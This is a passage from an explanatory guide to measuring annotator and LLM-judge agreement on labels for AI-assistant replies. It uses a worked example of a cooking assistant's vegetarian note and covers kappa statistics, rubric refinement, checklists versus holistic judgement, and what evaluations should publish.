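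| Low kappa, and both answers are common | The label depends on the reader, or the rule has gaps | Sort the disagreements |

Rare labels need one more check, because annotators can agree on hundreds of items where the label clearly doesn't apply and still disagree whenever it might. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures agreement only on items that at least one annotator marked "yes". In the pilot, at least one annotator said that the reply named the diet in 50 cases, and both did in 48 of them (96%). At least one called the assistant's conduct appropriate in 75 replies, and both did in 45 (60%). The answer "no" matters more to a team that is looking for faults, and at least one annotator gave it for 55 replies, while both did for 25 (45%).

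Rair and colleagues had five language models apply nine yes-or-no criteria to 4,699 sentences from business documents. When at least one model said that a sentence suggested quality, all five agreed 44.9% of the time. For "mandatory requirement", all five agreed only 20.1% of the time, and they split three to two in another 38.2% of cases. They suggest that words like "premium" often signal quality openly, whereas the criterion for "mandatory" left unclear whether the requirement had to be legal, contractual or merely practical.

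Raters can agree fairly well on real labels about whether a response meets a stated criterion. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models design software specifications, two reviewers made 852 such judgements and agreed on 89.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.75. *Ask or Answer* (2026) includes a label closer to the one on the vegetarian note. After practising on ten samples, three doctoral students rated replies about health misinformation. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 and was lowest for "personalized grounding", or how well the reply was grounded in the individual user's situation.

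### Sorting the disagreements

Ana and Ben disagreed about appropriateness on 30 replies. Before they discuss any of them, each writes a sentence explaining their label. The team then sorts the 30 cases by the sources of disagreement described earlier:

- Three are errors. Ben missed the bacon in a pasta recipe, for example.
- Four replies are ambiguous, such as "a hearty stew" with no ingredients.
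- Thirteen fall into gaps in the rule. Most come from users who were cooking for guests, and the rubric doesn't specify whose diet counts.
- Ten reflect different standards. Ana likes an assistant that opens with "Since you're vegetarian", and Ben finds it intrusive.

Gaps and differing standards can look alike. To tell them apart, the team can propose a rule and ask each annotator about it. If Ben says he would have followed the rule had he known it, the case was a gap. If he says he would follow it but thinks it is wrong, the two annotators have different standards. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recommends asking similar questions after a pilot, including whether a clearer task would remove the disagreement or whether the answer depends on personal judgement.

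Annotators who agree about everything in a text can also choose different labels if the form allows only one. Rair and colleagues found this with three categories of sales argument, including efficiency and user experience. "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive" fits both. Of the sentences that fitted at least one category, 44.6% fitted two or more. This count is generous because a sentence counted as fitting a category if any one of the five models assigned it that category.

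Still, five human experts also had trouble separating efficiency from user experience. In a smaller sample, they split between the two on 37.5% of the relevant sentences, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for the other two pairs of categories. Defining efficiency more carefully would not help with a sentence that is about both. The team has to allow several answers or decide which one takes priority. A form that makes annotators choose between "mentions the diet" and "gives the diet as a reason" would have the same problem, since "Since you're vegetarian, try lentil soup" does both.

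### A tighter rule and fresh replies

The cooking team now writes a longer rule for "used it appropriately". If users ask about their own food, the reply must not recommend meat. If they ask about food for others, it must suit what those people eat. If they ask about something else, it must not mention the user's diet. Replies about the user's own food may open with phrases such as "Since you're vegetarian".

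Ana and Ben then label 100 new replies, because they would remember the old ones. They both say yes to 50 and no to 30. They disagree on the other 20, with each of them saying yes to ten. Agreement has risen from 70% to 80%, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.58.

This looks like progress, but two samples of 100 replies are too small to confirm it. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in agreement runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points, and the team would need nearly 300 replies in each round to detect a rise of this size reliably. Ana and Ben have also discussed 30 cases together, which may have brought their views closer regardless of the rule. To test the rule itself, the team could give the same fresh replies to two new pairs of annotators, one using the old rule and the other using the new one.

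A team can tighten a rule by counting only what the text states. The procurement experts who worked with Rair and colleagues did this after they disagreed about sentences such as "We are deploying more police officers in the city". One expert saw a safety measure, another saw a benefit to residents, and a third reasoned that a safer city attracts tourists, who spend money there. Under the new rule, "reduces processing time by 30%" counts as a gain in efficiency, but "automated incident workflows" doesn't, however likely a gain is.

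Under this rule, an annotator labels "Try lentil soup" a "no" for acknowledgement, even if they suspect that the assistant used the note. This makes the label easier to check but narrows its meaning. The team should then call the label "states the diet as a reason", because the rule deliberately ignores any use of the note that the assistant doesn't state.

### The disagreement that remains

Ordinary slips could account for all 20 remaining disagreements. If Ana and Ben held the same standard and each mislabelled about 11% of replies at random, they would disagree on about 20 in 100. Having both label the 20 replies again a few weeks later would help identify the slips. Some of the disagreements that remain may come from another gap in the rule. A user who asks about a long train journey might be glad to hear about the vegetarian menu on board, but the new rule forbids mentioning it.

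The annotators may also lack information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines why doctors disagreed when they judged model replies in HealthBench, a test of health advice. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when information was missing that someone could have supplied, but hardly changed when the uncertainty was impossible to remove. This suggests that a team should show Ana and Ben the user's earlier messages before concluding that their values differ.

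This may not help much, because information gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in the doctors' disagreement. Most of the variation (81.8%) was specific to individual cases, and none of the features in the analysis explained much of it. A team may well find disagreements that it can't trace to any source.

The team could keep adding rules, but each new one will probably cover fewer replies. The team can reasonably stop when Ana and Ben understand the rule and the remaining cases have nothing in common. Both annotators approved of 50 replies, and at least one approved of 70, so the team can then report that between 50% and 70% of replies are appropriate, depending on whose judgement is used.

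### Changing the screen and the input

An observable label should stay the same when the team changes something unrelated to the reply, such as the layout of the form. The team can show "names the diet" and "used it appropriately" on one screen to a random half of its annotators and on separate screens to the rest. If the two groups give nearly the same answers for "names the diet" but different answers for "used it appropriately", the second label depends partly on the form. A stable label may still not be observable, because annotators could all be making the same guess.

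Giving an LLM judge each question in a separate prompt can greatly increase its agreement with human experts. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o answered yes-or-no questions about whether a response followed its instructions. The rank correlation between its scores and those of human experts was only 0.17 when it answered all the questions in one prompt, but 0.46 when each question had its own prompt. With a single prompt, its answers were heavily skewed towards "yes". The difference was much smaller when GPT-4o graded essays, and for some criteria the single prompt did better.

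No rubric can show whether the note changed the replies. To find out, the team runs each request twice, once with the vegetarian note and once with "The user eats meat", then counts the recommendations that contain meat in each set. Annotators can apply that label easily if the replies list ingredients. If meat appears in 12 of 100 replies with the vegetarian note and in 55 of 100 with the other, the note made a large difference, even if most of the replies never mention a diet.

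| Claim | Suitable method | What the team may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | A word list, or annotators with a written rule | How many replies contain the information |
| Support | Annotators who read each statement beside the full source | Whether the source justifies the statement, but not where the model got it |
| Acknowledgement | Annotators or an LLM judge, with a rule that counts only stated reasons | Whether the text gives the information as a reason, but not whether it was one |
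| Dependence | Repeated runs with the information changed or removed, and an observable label for the outputs | How much the change affected the outputs on average, but seldom which replies it affected |
| Appropriateness under a written standard | Trained annotators, a pilot and fresh items | How many replies meet that standard, but not whether the standard is right |
| Appropriateness as people see it | Many annotators from the relevant group, with every answer kept | How opinion in that group divides |

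### One standard or many views

The last two rows of the table correspond to two approaches to subjective labels, which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call prescriptive and descriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, all annotators apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines, while in descriptive annotation they give their own views and the team keeps the spread of answers.

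To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They assigned the annotators at random to three groups of 20:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
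| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Asking about "criteria" and adding a short definition did not improve agreement, but the detailed guidelines did. People given the short definition seem to have relied on their own views, since they disagreed about much the same posts as the group that gave personal opinions. A one-line definition of "appropriate" is therefore unlikely to be enough for the cooking team.

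A single standard makes sense when someone has to act on the labels. A company that moderates posts needs its models to follow its policy, so disagreement between annotators points to a fault the company can fix. Writing the standard down also lets outsiders object to it. But someone has to choose the standard, and it may ignore the views of people who had no say in it. Guidelines also can't cover every case, so annotators will always have to use some personal judgement.

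The rules can also drift away from what people mean by the word. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recounts how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by how violent they were. They worked hard to get high agreement and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

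Recording many views avoids this but costs more. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. One study of toxic language that they cite used 641 people and covered only 15 examples. When an item has no right answer, it is also hard to tell a careless label from an unusual opinion.

Rair and colleagues object that teams often settle on one approach before they have checked their criteria. They attribute most of the disagreement about "mandatory", which could look like a difference of opinion, to a decision that nobody had made. I find this persuasive as advice to check criteria before choosing an approach. They acknowledge that their method can't identify real differences of opinion by itself, because a split vote looks the same whether the rule is vague or people's values differ. Their main data also come from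 language models, which may share tendencies from similar training.

The cooking team can use both approaches in turn. It can first ask a broad group of users when they want an assistant to bring up their diet, then write a rule based on the answers and train annotators to apply it. Röttger and colleagues warn against failing to choose between the approaches, as the team did in its first version of "used it appropriately". Those labels recorded Ana's and Ben's opinions rather than the results of a user survey or a test against a policy.

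### Does a checklist lose what mattered?

Splitting a judgement into checkable items may leave out what the team cared about. A reply could avoid meat, mention the diet only once and stay on topic, yet still sound as if the assistant were reciting a file on the user.

Checklists can make judges more consistent. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions, LLM judges first scored answers on a few abstract qualities, and the rank correlation between their scores was 0.35. It rose to 0.82 when the judges used a fixed list of five to eight concrete criteria per question. *SCALES* (2026), which also turns evaluations into yes-or-no checklists, suggests a reason. A judge that misreads one question is unlikely to misread all the related ones, so the share of "yes" answers stays stable. But agreement between language models doesn't show that a checklist covers what matters. If it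 leaves out something important, every judge will miss it, and *OpenBioRQ* has not yet compared its scores with those of human experts.

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. Six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, with three physicians rating each answer. They rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence. The table gives their agreement as Randolph's kappa, with two figures for the sentence ratings because the researchers summarised them in two ways.

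| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Whether it communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that a doctor can check one sentence against medical knowledge, but that its relevance depends on the sentences around it. A missing warning isn't in any sentence. The high figures for correctness need some caution because Randolph's kappa assumes that every answer option is equally likely by chance, so unlike Cohen's kappa, it stays high when nearly all the sentences are correct. The fall in agreement on relevance is harder to attribute to the choice of statistic.

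*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for the objection. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged them. For some tasks, the lawyers scored each response with a detailed rubric written by legal experts. For others, they chose the better of two responses. The average rank correlation with the intended order of quality was 0.908 for the pooled choices but 0.150 for the pooled rubric scores, although scoring took more than twice as long as choosing.

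The contrast is smaller for single judgements. A lawyer's choice favoured the response with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores. Pooling about 17 choices for each pair of quality levels turned this modest advantage into a nearly perfect order. The better responses were also usually longer. Using extra comparisons in which the weaker response was longer, Yang and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Applied to the overall figure, this would leave the lawyers' choices about 6 points above chance, compared with about 4 points for the rubric scores, which were not corrected for length. Length may be part of quality in legal work, so removing its effect entirely could understate how well the lawyers judged quality.

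The rubrics may have been a poor fit. On about three-quarters of the comparisons between levels, a criterion gave both responses the same number of points, so the scores usually didn't reflect the differences the researchers had built in. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether other rubrics would have done better.

How a team combines the answers to separate questions can also affect agreement with people. In the test by Huynh and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed better with people on one overall score for following instructions (0.54) than on the share of "yes" answers to separate questions (0.47 at best). The researchers suspect that the share is a poor summary because it gives every question the same weight. For example, a dinner suggestion that meets nine out of ten dietary criteria gets 90%, even if it includes ham and the tenth criterion was to leave ham out.

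A single total can also hide which qualities the readers agreed about. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of Korean writing, the readers' scores had a reliability of 0.82 for the total but only 0.41 for creativity and 0.23 for natural phrasing. An overall grade would also have hidden a gap in *Autorubric* (2026), where a judge caught 70% of the cases on brevity but only 14% of those on verbosity. An item that doesn't track people's overall scores may still be worth keeping. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* that such items often matched criteria people had written themselves, so the overall scores may be what is inconsistent.

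The objection therefore applies to qualities of a whole reply, such as relevance or tact, but mostly not to claims a reader can check in one place. The cooking team can keep "names the diet" and "recommends meat" as separate items and have other annotators choose the better of two whole replies. If those annotators keep preferring replies that score worse on the checklist, the checklist is missing something.

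### What to publish

Readers can't tell what a label means without the rule behind it, and researchers often leave the rule out. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 conference papers in which people had evaluated long texts written by models. They checked each paper for 20 details that someone would need to repeat or interpret the evaluation. These are some of the results:

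| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Number of items labelled | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Guidelines given to annotators | 52% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | 31% |
| The labelling screen or its code | 28% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |

The median paper reported seven of the 20 details, although Mei and colleagues expected 15 or 16 to apply to most studies. They counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it, so reporting is probably worse than the median suggests. None of the papers had calculated in advance how many items it needed. With that calculation, the cooking team would have seen the problem with its two samples of 100.

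Even careful authors can report agreement figures inconsistently. Mei and colleagues offer an example paragraph describing their own labelling, which reports 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions and a kappa of 0.54. Their methods section gives 81% and 0.51 for what appears to be the same check. Publishing every annotator's labels lets readers recalculate such figures.

If some labels are unreliable, a team can publish them without basing conclusions on them. Davide and Collovà reported the five finer labels from the Minerva-7B study for description only. They also reported that, before the two annotators resolved their disagreements, one had counted 13 corrected answers out of 25 and the other 11.

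For the cooking team, a short passage would cover most of what readers need:

> Two annotators who had not worked on the assistant labelled 100 replies independently. They saw the user's question, the stored note and the reply, but not which version of the assistant wrote it. Both annotators used the second version of our rule. They agreed that 50 replies were appropriate and 30 were inappropriate, and disagreed on 20, ten each way (kappa 0.58). We kept both labels for the replies they disagreed on. The appendix contains both versions of the rule, a screenshot of the labelling screen and every label.
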